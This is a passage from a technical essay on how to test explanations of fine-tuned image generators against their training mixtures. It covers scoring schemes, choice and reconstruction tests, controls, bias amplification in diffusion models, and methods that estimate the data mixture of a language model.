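The word "sports" is only loosely related to "athlete", but it selects almost exactly the right entries. "Music" gets the same grade for "artist" but selects many wrong ones. In the last two rows, one description covers two categories, as the vague phrase "a modern artistic style" does. If a description selects all of two equally sized categories and nothing else, its F1 for each is 0.67, close to the observed scores.

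Testers could apply this method to pictures by having a vision-language model check every picture from the personalised model for each aspect named in the explanation. The share of pictures that fit would give the amount of that aspect, which is more direct than guessing a share from "slightly". But the amount would come from the checker and the pictures, and the explanation would supply only the aspects' names. The amount would also reflect what the model draws, which may differ from what it was trained on.

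### Why long lists score well

Dunlap et al. and Truetsch et al. report both the grade of a method's first answer and the best grade among its first k answers. On the hard pairs, VisDiff's accuracy rose from 0.61 for one answer to 0.80 for the best of five. Scoring the best of five is reasonable for a tool whose users will check all five suggestions themselves, but extra answers also raise the chance of a lucky match. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of matching, the chance of at least one match in five would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

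The best-of-five score also makes differences between methods look smaller. On the easy pairs, a version of VisDiff that ranked its answers using captions scored 0.60 on its first answer, while the standard version scored 0.88. Their best-of-five scores were 0.92 and 0.99.

A mixture explanation describes the whole model, so every item in it should count towards the score. FineXL needed 33 concepts on the synthetic set, and a list that long is likely to contain a match for any style. If only two of the 33 matched the two true aspects, completeness would be 100% and soundness 6%. That soundness score would be too low if concepts such as "bright colors" were true parts of a cartoon style, so the tester should group the concepts that belong together before scoring.

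Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem in their clustering test by having each method produce as many descriptions as there are true categories, then pairing each description with one category. They choose the pairing with the largest total overlap between the texts each description selects and the texts in its paired category. "Modern" could then count for vivid or abstract, but not both.

A judge validated on one task may also be unreliable on another. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had a language model write summaries of other models' strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen volunteers rated excerpts for relevance, informativeness and clarity, and language models rated them under the same instructions. The two sets of ratings agreed only weakly to moderately, and giving the models examples of human ratings didn't help much. A judge of proportions would need to be validated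 separately, on explanations that name the right aspects but give the wrong amounts.

### Choosing the right description from a list

In a choice test, a reader receives an explanation and picks the description or mixture it fits best. Nobody has to decide how similar two texts are, and there is a clear level of chance. Wang and Gao's check of style names on the synthetic set worked this way, with GPT-4o choosing the description. Their full results include lists of ten options and a third source of concepts, Qwen2-VL-7B:

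| Source of the concepts | 5 options | 10 options | 15 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| *Random choice* | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |

With 15 options, GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2-VL comes from only two styles. GPT-4o was also matching its own concepts in the top row, and it may interpret its own vocabulary more easily.

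Llama's results show how much the score depends on the wrong options. With five options its concepts seem as good as GPT-4o's, but with 15 they led to the wrong style five times. Wang and Gao don't explain how they chose the options for the shorter lists. If they chose them at random, and each of the five failed styles has one look-alike among the other 14, the look-alike had a 29% chance (4/14) of being on a list of five and a 64% chance of being on a list of ten. That would produce about 1.4 failures on average with five options and 3.2 with ten. Llama had none with five and two with ten, which is compatible with this explanation given the small numbers. Its perfect score with five options may therefore only mean that the confusing styles were missing from the short lists.

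A longer list isn't necessarily harder. Fourteen unrelated styles would be easier to rule out than one near-synonym, and for mixtures the difficulty depends on whether the wrong options differ in their aspects or only in their amounts. "Vivid, slightly abstract" would do very differently on these three lists:

- If the wrong options are mixtures of other styles, such as cartoon and watercolour, the names alone lead to the right answer.
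- If the options are the six mixtures of vivid, abstract and base data in halves, the right one is the only option with both aspects. The phrase succeeds again, despite the misleading "slightly".
- If the list also contains 75% vivid and 25% abstract, a careful reader would choose that and be wrong.

To test whether an explanation conveys amounts, a tester needs a list of options that contain the same aspects in different proportions. A list whose options contain different aspects tests whether the explanation names the right ones. Reporting results for the two kinds of list separately would show whether an explanation failed on the names or the proportions.

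### Putting the explanation to use

A reader choosing between written options can still score well by matching words. Yang and colleagues tested whether their summaries, called Report Cards, could help someone tell two models apart by their behaviour. A language model, the guesser, received two cards and two sets of answers to the same three questions, and had to match each card to the answers from that model. It did this with the cards and answers in both orders, so that a preference for the first position couldn't affect the result. The test covered nine models, and a random guess would be right half the time.

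Yang and colleagues compared the cards with two alternatives. In one, the guesser saw a few sample answers from each model instead of a card. The other, called the constant predictor, used no description at all and simply assigned the better set of answers to the model with the higher overall score. These are some of the results:

| Topic of the questions | Constant predictor | Sample answers | Report Cards |
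|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (high school) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Physics (high school) | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Biology (high school) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Accepting changes to its own goals | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

In mathematics, the cards reached an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.72 for the constant predictor, which is based only on knowing which model is stronger. The cards' advantage was never more than 0.03 on the seven school and college subjects. It was much larger on the questions about the models' goals and preferences, where knowing the stronger model helps little.

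Sample answers did even better on those two topics, probably because some models often used characteristic phrases. When Yang and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the final choices, the cards did best. Image tests have similar shortcuts. If a personalised model was trained mostly on harbours, a guesser could recognise its pictures by the boats and ignore the style. Using the same prompts for both models would remove some of these clues.

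Use tests also need enough pictures. Suppose one model was trained on half vivid and half abstract pictures and a second on 75% vivid and 25% abstract, and each generates wholly vivid or wholly abstract pictures in those proportions on average. With three pictures from each model, even a guesser who fully understands both explanations would tell the models apart only 73% of the time, because the second model will sometimes produce as many abstract pictures as the first, or more. With 20 pictures from each, the figure rises to about 95%. Explaining the first model as "vivid, slightly abstract" would probably fail with either number of pictures, since that description fits the second model better.

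Another test by Yang and colleagues could be used to score whether explanations rank models in the right order, without converting words into numbers. A judge read two cards and decided which model was better, and many such comparisons gave each model a rating. Yang and colleagues then compared these ratings with ratings based on the models' actual answers. For mixtures, a reader could compare two explanations and decide which model is more abstract. If one explanation is "vivid, slightly abstract" and the other, for a model trained only on vivid pictures, is "strong colours", the reader would correctly choose the first without assigning a number to "slightly".

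### Reconstructing a model's output

Reconstruction demands more of readers than matching does. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people five sliders that controlled a generative model's output. Participants had to adjust the sliders until the output was at least 90% the same as a target, and could skip a target after 30 seconds. In some models each slider had one clear meaning, such as size or horizontal position, while in others, called entangled, each slider changed several things at once.

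For simple shapes, people completed 75% of the targets with the clear model and 15% with the entangled one. For curves made of a line and a wave, the figures were 83% and 34%. Each kind of output had only 15 participants, but the differences were large and consistent.

Ross and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice test, in which people saw an output and decided whether one slider was low, medium or high. The test did not reliably separate the models. For the curves, people who saw example outputs for each answer were right 81% of the time with the entangled model and 65% with the clear one. Participants who thought aloud said they matched the pictures by eye without trying to understand the sliders. Some of the entangled model's examples were so alike that matching was trivial. With the clear models, the lowest and highest values of a rotation looked nearly the same.

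A reader could use three sliders to set how many vivid, abstract and base pictures appear in a gallery, adjusting them until the gallery fitted the explanation. If a reader given "vivid, slightly abstract" chose 70% vivid and 30% abstract pictures, the overlap with the true mixture would be 0.80. The personalised model's own pictures would have to stay hidden, because otherwise the reader could match them by eye, as Ross and colleagues' participants did. This method still converts words into proportions, but a reader who can see what 30% looks like may set a more meaningful amount than one who has to invent a number.

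### Controls

Swapping explanations between models is an easy way to check any of these scores. If the swap is limited to the six mixtures of the same two styles, each explanation still names the relevant styles but is no longer matched to its mixture. Random swapping should then give about 17% correct answers when each mixture is equally common. Chg2Cap's descriptions were of little use, yet they led to the right mixture in nearly half of Wang and Gao's cases. If they still did so after swapping, something else in the procedure would be responsible.

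Zhong and colleagues ran a similar control on collections of texts whose topics, places and languages changed over time. Shuffling the texts, which removed all information about time, lowered the average F1 from 0.64 to 0.47. The method therefore achieved more than two thirds of its original score without the information it was supposed to use.

The tester can measure the converter separately by writing correct descriptions of the known mixtures and converting those. This estimates c in the formula above, and converting deliberately uninformative texts estimates g. Repeating this with several converters from different developers would show how much the scores depend on the choice of converter. If VisDiff scores higher than GSCLIP with one converter and lower with another, the test can't rank them.

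People should also convert at least a sample of the texts into proportions, since the explanations are meant for people. Several people should read each text, because readers assign very different numbers to the same word. The spread of their answers also shows how vague the wording is. If ten readers of "vivid, slightly abstract" put the abstract share anywhere from 5% to 50%, the phrase is vague, even if their average is close to the truth.

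Both people and models should be allowed to answer "cannot tell". If this scores zero, like a wrong answer, guessing is always the better strategy. With six equally common mixtures, the tester can give one sixth of a point for "cannot tell", which is what a random guess earns on average. Leaving such answers out of a mixture test would favour methods whose texts are too vague to convert in the difficult cases. Montero and colleagues excluded 349 of GPT-4o's 4,560 answers, about 8%, because it had replied "I don't know" or hadn't followed the instructions, but this is reasonable in a study of how models use words.

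Finally, testers can ask every explainer for shares directly. This would remove the converter, but it might not improve the results. The naive method already asks GPT-4o for scores, and it identified fewer mixtures than VisDiff did with converted text. In Montero and colleagues' test, the general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, tended to underestimate the share of squares when it was above one half. Counting squares is much simpler than judging abstraction. It would be best to report two scores for each method, one from its own numbers and one from its converted text. If FineXL's lead over VisDiff held only for converted text, the conversion would be the most likely cause.

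## Do training proportions describe what the model learned?

Scoring an explanation against the training mixture assumes that a model learns abstraction at half strength if half of its training pictures are abstract. Wang and Gao define level both as divergence from the base model's outputs and as share of the training data, and these definitions agree only if that assumption holds. FineXL analyses only generated pictures, but its explanations are scored against the training proportions.

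Suppose that training on the mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0) produces a model whose pictures are 60% vivid, 30% abstract and 10% like the base model's. An explanation that reports exactly these shares has an overlap of 0.80 with the training mixture. If the possible answers are the six mixtures whose shares are multiples of one half, the nearest is half vivid and half abstract, so the explanation counts as correct. If the shares can be multiples of one quarter, both (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) are nearer, so the same explanation counts as wrong even though it is faithful to the model. Finer steps make a test more informative, but they make it depend more on the assumption that training proportions describe what the model learned.

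### How one style can dominate

A style that the base model already draws has a head start. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, give a formula that shows how much this could matter. Their method, FineXtract, which has no connection with FineXL, recovers training pictures from fine-tuned image generators. It treats the fine-tuned model as a compromise between the base model and the training data:

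p_new(x) ∝ p_base(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ.

Here p_base is the base model's distribution of pictures, q is the distribution of the training pictures, and λ rises from 0 towards 1 as training goes on. If the base model's vivid and abstract pictures resemble those in the training data, the ratio of vivid to abstract pictures after training is

(base ratio)^(1−λ) × (training ratio)^λ.

Suppose the base model draws vivid pictures ten times as often as abstract ones, and the training data have equal numbers of both. The fine-tuned model then draws 76 vivid pictures for every 24 abstract ones at λ = 0.5, 61 for every 39 at λ = 0.8, and equal numbers only at λ = 1. Wu and colleagues use the formula to guide extraction, not to predict proportions, so these figures are only illustrations. But they show that the same training mixture can produce different effective mixtures, depending on how long training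 lasts.

Experiments with faces also show that balanced data can produce unbalanced outputs. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) reports this imbalance in diffusion models, and reports that its size depended on the dataset and the number of training pictures. Generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, showed much less of it.

When the training data are unbalanced, diffusion models may exaggerate the majority's share. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) shows a case where a deeper model drew a non-blond man (40.81% of the training data) in place of a blond man (0.86%). A single pair of pictures isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

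Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found over thousands of pictures that the same trained model can produce a feature either less or more often than it appears in the training data. In one experiment, they trained a model on handwritten digits, 90% of which had a background colour that matched the digit. The share of matching colours in the generated pictures was below 90% when the model used few steps and above 90% when it used many.

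They found a similar trend in Stable Diffusion 2.1-base, a close relative of the model that Wang and Gao personalised. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. The share of women therefore fell from about 5% to about 1%, although the model did not change.

The *guidance scale*, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt, also matters. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference by a factor w. Roos and colleagues found that higher values of w favoured the majority. If the prediction without the prompt favours neither style, guidance should raise the ratio between the styles to the power 1 + w. A lead of 61 to 39 would become about 80 to 20 at w = 2. Real generators follow this rule only loosely, but a small imbalance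 from training could still grow when someone uses the model.

None of these experiments involved personalised models, and we can't use them to predict which style would be stronger in an equal mixture, where neither has a majority. But in a mixture of a quarter vivid, a quarter abstract and half base data, the base data are the largest group, so majority amplification would make both styles weaker than their shares suggest.

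### Prompts can favour one style

People usually request pictures with shorter and plainer text than the captions in the training data, and this alone can change the proportions. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that women made up 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training pictures but only 10% of those it generated. The apparent amplification disappeared when the comparison included only training pictures whose captions, like the prompts, didn't mention gender. Roos and colleagues note that this correction removed much, but not all, of the amplification across the whole study.

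Fine-tuned models depend on their captions too. Wu and colleagues tried to extract training pictures from models personalised on artists from WikiArt. At their looser standard of similarity, they recovered 35% of the pictures with the full training caption, 15% with a three-word caption inferred from the model's weights, and none without a caption. Recovering exact pictures is harder than drawing in their style, so changing the prompt may affect style less than these figures suggest.

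In the running example, a captioning model might describe a vivid picture as "a man riding a moped" and an abstract one as "an abstract painting with red shapes". Fine-tuning would then link the abstract style to the word "abstract". If a tester later asked for ordinary objects, the prompts would be more like the vivid captions, and the model might draw mostly vivid pictures. Adding "abstract" to the prompts could reverse the result. Luo and colleagues' estimates for language models also depend on the style of the prompts.

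### Do two styles blend?

Training on two styles might also give every picture a third look that matches neither. Wu and colleagues come closest to testing this. They built ten training sets, each with five photographs of objects from the DreamBooth collection and five paintings from WikiArt, and compared the resulting models with models trained on separate data:

| Measure | Separate data | Mixed data |
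|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the training pictures (DINO) | 0.533 | 0.266 |
| Picture quality (CLIP-IQA) | 0.697 | 0.447 |
| Training pictures recovered by FineXtract | 55% | 18% |

They conclude that mixed data are harder for a model to learn. The strongest evidence for this seems to be the fall in fidelity, but that may result from how the score is calculated. DINO fidelity is usually the average similarity across all pairs of one generated picture and one training picture. With two equally common kinds of training picture, half of these pairs compare a painting with a photograph. If the similarity of those pairs is about zero, a model that learned both kinds perfectly well would score 0.533/2 = 0.267, almost exactly the observed value.

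Wu and colleagues' test with several artists fits the same explanation. Fidelity was 0.458 with one artist in each training set, 0.387 with two and 0.343 with five. For k equally common artists, the expected score is

s/k + (1 − 1/k)c,

where s is the similarity within an artist's work and c is the similarity between artists. With s = 0.458, the result for two artists implies a c of 0.32, and the result for five implies 0.31. Simple averaging therefore explains both falls without any loss of learning.

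The score also can't detect whether one kind of image dominates the model's output. If the training data are half photographs and half paintings, half of all pairs match in kind regardless of how many of each the model produces.

The other two measures don't have this problem. CLIP-IQA rates each picture on its own, and the recovery rate depends on the closest match to each training picture. Both fell sharply when Wu and colleagues mixed photographs with paintings, so some of the damage was probably real. For mixtures of artists, which are more like Wang and Gao's mixtures of styles, the evidence is weaker. The recovery rate was 22% with one artist, 20% with two and 23% with five, while the CLIP-IQA score fell from 0.525 to 0.441 and then rose to 0.478.

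Wu and colleagues don't give separate results for the photographs and the paintings, so it's unclear whether one kind was affected more. The scores also don't show whether the model blended the two or drew both badly.

### Training steps and editing strength as levels

For a single aspect, Wang and Gao use the number of training steps, from 20 to 200, as a proxy for its level. They argue that further training moves the model's outputs closer to the training data, so the effect grows until the model overfits, though not necessarily linearly.

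This is a reasonable basis for ranking models if the effect is still growing at 200 steps. The number of steps alone can't show whether it is, because the learning rate sets how far each step can move the model. Wu and colleagues trained on ten paintings for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000002, while Wang and Gao used a rate 50 times higher, 0.0001. With Adam, the training algorithm Wang and Gao used, the learning rate is roughly the most that a weight can move in one step. If Wu and colleagues also used Adam, 40 of Wang and Gao's steps could move the weights as far as Wu and colleagues' entire run. Some of the higher levels may therefore be hard to tell apart because the style had already stopped getting stronger.

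Such *saturation* would limit how well even a perfect explanation could score. Suppose the five most heavily trained of ten models produce equally strong versions of a style. A method that ranks the five less trained models correctly can still only order the top five at random, which gives an expected rank error of (5² − 1)/(3 × 10) = 0.8. That is slightly more than FineXL's error on the synthetic set, so the style probably didn't saturate that early there.

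In the moustache experiment, the level was the strength of an edit, which involved no training data at all. FineXL's coefficients rose steeply and then flattened. The table puts both scales on a range from 0 to 1 to make them comparable:

| Editing strength | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineXL's coefficient | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Strength, rescaled | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
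| Coefficient, rescaled | 0 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1 |

These coefficients score perfectly when judged by rank, but their mean absolute error is 0.15, compared with 0.30 for always guessing 0.5. Most of the error comes from the middle level, where the coefficient is 0.42 too high.

FineXL's coefficients are right if the moustache is already full at strength 5, but wrong if it keeps growing after that. In the first case, the editing scale is a bad measure of level. People could settle this by looking at pairs of faces at strengths 5 and 9 and choosing the one with the fuller moustache.

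Ranks don't need a linear scale, but they become unreliable where the curve is flat. Suppose each coefficient varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.03. The models at strengths 7 and 9 would then swap places about 24% of the time, while those at strengths 1 and 3 would almost never swap. An explanation could therefore lose marks mainly for failing to rank faces that look the same.

### When the model didn't use the planted answer

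Researchers who explain graph neural networks have argued about this problem for years. These networks classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Testers create a known answer by attaching a small pattern, such as five points linked in the shape of a house, to a random graph and letting the pattern determine the graph's class. A good explanation should then identify the pattern.

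Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that this comparison can mislead. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises their objections, most of which have a counterpart in mixtures:

- The network may choose one class by default and look only for evidence of the other, so it never uses the first class's pattern. Similarly, fine-tuning on vivid pictures may change little in a base model that already draws vividly.
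- Part of a pattern may be enough to identify the class. A personalised model may likewise learn an artist's palette but not the brushwork.
- A trivial method may find the pattern without examining the network. For mixtures, guessing equal shares can have the same effect.
- The network may have learned the task badly, and then a poor explanation may be the network's fault. The same is true of a personalised model with too little training.

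*XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) describes networks that apparently learned something other than the patterns planted in their training data. In one dataset, graphs in one class had a house attached and graphs in the other had a ring of five points. All the networks classified every graph correctly. However, a house has one more link than a ring, so a network could also separate the classes by the average number of links per point, which was 2.08 in one class and 2 in the other. One type of network apparently did this on three of the four datasets. Its explanations scored 0.70 to 0.81 against the planted patterns, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.99 to 1.00 against the points with many links.

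The objection is weaker for image generators, because training penalises them for every part of a picture they fail to reproduce, while a classifier can ignore most of a graph if one clue is enough. A generator is therefore more likely to learn abstraction in the wrong amount than to ignore it completely, so the planted names of the aspects are safer to use than the planted shares.

The main argument for planted answers is that testers choose them before anyone sees an explanation. Other standards tend to depend on the explainer or on similar tools. Fontanesi and colleagues found their second rule partly by studying the explanations, though they then checked separately that it distinguished the classes. On one dataset, a popular explanation method matched this rule almost perfectly for all three networks, including two that seemed to rely on the planted pattern in other datasets. So a close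 match with a rule found after seeing explanations may reflect the explanation method more than the network.

Removing part of the input and checking whether the output changes isn't a reliable substitute either. If either of two patterns is enough to determine the class and a graph has both, removing one doesn't change the output, even though the network uses both. Chaszczewicz reports that, for such reasons, Faber and colleagues still recommend synthetic data with planted answers, but better designed. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) uses scores based on a network's behaviour as an alternative to planted answers, but supports them by showing that they correlate strongly with scores against planted answers on three datasets.

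A better design would plant only what the model can learn. Tortorella (2025) selects patterns that graph networks can distinguish. For mixtures, testers could first train a separate model on each style and drop any style that raters can't recognise in its output. This would remove styles the model can't learn, but it wouldn't guarantee that two learnable styles appear in the right proportions.

### Measuring the effective mixture

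The remedy is to keep the training mixture as one standard and measure the effective mixture as another. Roos and colleagues describe the basic procedure, which is to generate many pictures, have a classifier or a person decide whether each has a given property, and calculate the share that do, with a confidence interval. To identify men and women, for example, they ask LLaVA, a vision-language model, a yes-or-no question.

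For the running example, a tester could generate one picture for each of 400 ordinary prompts and mix them with pictures from the base model. Raters who don't know which model made which picture then label each one as vivid, abstract, both or neither. A style classifier could label the pictures more cheaply. The tester should train it on labelled pictures that weren't used to train the personalised model, and shouldn't use CLIP, because FineXL uses CLIP too and the two could make the same mistakes. The tester also has to correct for the classifier's known errors, as Luo and colleagues do for text.

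Suppose the raters label 240 of the personalised model's pictures vivid, 120 abstract and 40 neither. The effective mixture is then (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The 95% intervals are about 55% to 65% for vivid and 26% to 35% for abstract, so chance is unlikely to explain the departure from equal shares. Every explanation now gets two scores:

| Answer (vivid, abstract, base) | Overlap with the training mixture | Overlap with the effective mixture |
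|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Equal shares | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0), the training mixture itself | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The answer (0.4, 0.6, 0) reports twice as much abstraction as the pictures show, yet it scores higher than a perfect description of the pictures when answers are scored only against the training mixture. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) offers a precedent for separate scores, because it scores an explanation's match with the planted pattern separately from its match with the network's predictions.

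*GInX-Eval* (2023) treats the planted answer as one of the explanations under test, and the last row does the same with the training mixture. Its overlap with the effective mixture shows how far training and sampling moved the model away from its data. We define *error* as one minus overlap, so the training mixture has an error of 0.20 against the effective mixture. An explanation with an error of e against the effective mixture must then have an error between |0.20 − e| and 0.20 + e against the training mixture. When the gap between the two mixtures is large, we can infer little about the explainer from a low score against the training mixture.

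Which score matters more depends on the user. Someone choosing an adapter wants to know what images it will produce, so the effective mixture is the better standard. The training mixture is the better standard for someone investigating what a publisher trained on, because even a perfect description of the adapter's images could mislead them.

The effective mixture is valid only for particular prompts and settings, so testers should report the guidance scale and the number of sampling steps, which Wang and Gao don't. Roos and colleagues suggest that a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the model learned. The settings people normally choose are more relevant to users. Measuring the mixture at two or three settings would show how much it changes.

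Blended pictures need a different measurement. If every picture is moderately vivid and moderately abstract, raters may label all 400 "both", and dividing them into vivid and abstract pictures would not describe the model. Raters could instead compare each picture with reference pictures of increasing vividness and abstraction. The tester would then report how many pictures show each style and how strongly, because a model that makes half its pictures fully abstract differs from one that makes every picture half abstract. FineXL calculates its coefficients from an average over all the pictures, so it could give both models the same coefficient.

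## When can different mixtures be told apart?

If two styles look almost the same, a model trained on 70% of one and 30% of the other will produce much the same pictures as a model trained on the reverse. If an explanation gets these proportions wrong, the method behind it may have failed to use evidence in the model, or the model may not contain enough evidence to recover them. To tell these cases apart, a tester must find out whether any method could recover the mixture from the model.

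Estimators that output only numbers can help show whether mixtures can be told apart. They assign a share to each category in a fixed list, which avoids the problems of wording an explanation and deciding what counts as an aspect. If an estimator recovers a mixture and an explanation doesn't, the evidence was available but the explanation didn't reflect it. Several such estimators exist for language models, where the categories are kinds of text, such as web pages and computer code.

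*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method that uses the tokenizer, the component that splits text into short pieces, instead of the model. Developers usually build a tokenizer by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, so each merge is evidence about what the sample contained. Suppose the sample contains only English and Python code. The merged pair occurs five times per thousand pairs in English and once in Python, while a rival pair occurs twice in English and six times in Python. If e is the share of English, then 5e + (1 − e) must be at least 2e + 6(1 − e), so e is at least 62.5%. Thousands of merges narrow the range further.

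With five languages, the typical error in the estimated shares was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of mostly English text, such as books and encyclopedia articles, it was about 1.3 points, because these kinds share most of their vocabulary. The method relies on the tokenizer, which fine-tuning normally leaves unchanged, so it can't reveal what personalisation added.

Liang, Zhao and colleagues instead classified 100,000 texts generated by an open model, MAP-NEO 7B (*Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, 2024). They estimated the shares of web pages and code well, but not the shares of other categories. Chen, Miao and colleagues reviewed both methods and found that they were still significantly limited in accuracy and usability (*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, 2026).

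### Correcting a classifier's mistakes

Counting a classifier's answers gives the wrong shares if the classifier often confuses two categories. LLMSurgeon, which Luo and colleagues introduced in May 2026, measures this confusion on labelled text and then corrects for it.

Let Cᵢⱼ be the average probability the classifier gives to category j when the text comes from category i. These averages form the *confusion matrix* C, with one row for each true category. Every row sums to one, and a perfect classifier would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

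Now let mᵢ be the share of category i in the model's generated text. Each category contributes to the classifier's average output in proportion to its share, so the average output for category j is

oⱼ = m₁C₁ⱼ + m₂C₂ⱼ + … + m_K C_Kⱼ.

For all categories at once, this is

o = Cᵀm,

where Cᵀ is the transposed matrix, with its rows and columns swapped. The labelled text gives C and the generated text gives o, which leaves only m unknown. LLMSurgeon looks for the shares that bring Cᵀm as close as possible to o, allowing only shares that sum to one and aren't negative. Without these limits, sampling noise could lead to answers such as 104% of one category and −4% of another.

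The correction assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on generated text as on labelled text. Luo and colleagues call this assumption *label shift*, because the shares of the categories may shift between training data and output while the text within each category stays the same. Mansour and Heckel (2024) provide some support for it in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. They trained a classifier to distinguish three collections of web text. It correctly classified 89.8% of the original texts and 89.2% of the texts generated by three models, each trained on one of the collections. None of these models had been further trained as an assistant, and Luo and colleagues warn that such training can shift a model's output away from its original mixture.

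### How similarity magnifies errors

Suppose there are two categories, A and B, with true shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The classifier answers "A" for 90% of the texts from A and 20% of those from B. On average, it will answer "A" for

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69

of the generated texts. Working backwards, the share of A is (0.69 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70, which is correct. If sampling noise raises the observed 0.69 to 0.71, the estimate becomes 0.73. An error of 0.02 in the observation has turned into an error of about 0.03.

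If A and B are much more alike, the classifier might answer "A" for 55% of the texts from A and 45% of those from B. The expected observation is 0.52, and the estimate is (0.52 − 0.45)/(0.55 − 0.45) = 0.70, again correct. But an observation of 0.54 gives an estimate of 0.90, so the same error of 0.02 in the observation causes an error of 0.20 in the estimate.

If the classifier's two rates are a and b, an error in the observation grows by a factor of 1/(a − b), which is 1.4 for the first pair and 10 for the second. If a and b are equal, every mixture gives the same observation, so the classifier provides no information about the shares.

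More text reduces sampling noise, but it takes far more text when the categories are similar. Reducing the standard error of the estimate to 0.02 requires about 1,100 generated texts for the first pair and about 62,000 for the second, assuming that each text gets a single label. More text does not correct errors in the confusion matrix. If the classifier recognises 53% of generated texts from A instead of the 55% measured on labelled text, the estimate for the second pair falls from 0.70 to 0.56, however many texts there are. For the first pair, a drop from 90% to 88% would lower the estimate only to 0.68.

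With three or more categories, a mixture can be impossible to recover even if all the categories are easy to tell apart as sets. For example, a base model might draw vivid pictures half the time and abstract ones the other half, and these might look just like the vivid and abstract training pictures. Base data would then be the same as an equal mixture of the two styles. With weights listed in the order vivid, abstract, base, nobody could tell (0.5, 0.5, 0) from (0, 0, 1) by looking at the pictures.

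### What LLMSurgeon recovered

Luo and colleagues call their eight documented models LLMScan. The table leaves out StarCoder, whose programming languages proved too hard to separate. The last two columns show the overlap two uninformed guesses would reach, calculated from the documented shares.

| Model | Categories | LLMSurgeon | Equal shares | Web pages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 6 | 95.1% | 35.1% | 81.6% |
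| LLaMA-1-65B | 6 | 94.3% | 35.1% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 94.5% | 35.6% | 81.1% |
| Amber-13B | 6 | 78.9% | 41.5% | 68.5% |
| Pythia-12B | 17 | 66.0% | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 17 | 63.2% | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 17 | 61.9% | 52.3% | 34.1% |

With six broad categories, LLMSurgeon beat both guesses for every model, although its lead over "web pages only" was just 10 to 14 points. Scientific papers from arXiv and questions from Stack Exchange each made up 2.5% of LLaMA-1-7B's data, but LLMSurgeon estimated both at below 0.1%. An estimate can therefore have a 95% overlap with the true mixture while almost entirely missing two of the six categories.

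For these four models, the correction raised scores by only 0.9 to 1.7 points over the classifier's raw averages, so most of the success comes from having categories that are easy to tell apart. With seventeen narrower categories, which are harder to distinguish, LLMSurgeon's lead over equal shares shrank to between 10 and 14 points.

### Can anyone separate C4 from Common Crawl?

Luo and colleagues merged Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with C4, a filtered collection taken from it, so only one of the six categories is for web pages. When they kept the two apart, the overlap fell from 95.1% to 42.4% for LLaMA-1-7B and from 94.5% to 19.5% for OLMo-1B. They conclude that the two sources have essentially the same content, so the classifier can't distinguish them.

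But being unable to tell the two sources apart would not fully explain the low score for LLaMA-1-7B. Hayase and colleagues list the documented shares as 67% Common Crawl and 15% C4. If LLMSurgeon had kept its total for web pages and split it evenly between the two, the overlap would have been about 69%. If it had swapped their shares, the overlap would have been about 43%, close to the observed score. Even giving all seven categories equal shares would have produced an overlap of 47%. The evidence LLMSurgeon used to distinguish the two sources was apparently strong but wrong.

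Mansour and Heckel did much better with the same two sources. They used a model trained on SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of text from seven sources, and classified 2,048 texts it generated from single random words or word pieces. Their estimates of the mixture were close for most sources and only slightly off for C4 and Common Crawl. In another test, their classifier sorted original texts from six sources, including these two, with 98.25% accuracy. Even if every mistake involved C4 or Common Crawl, it classified roughly 95% of the texts from those two correctly.

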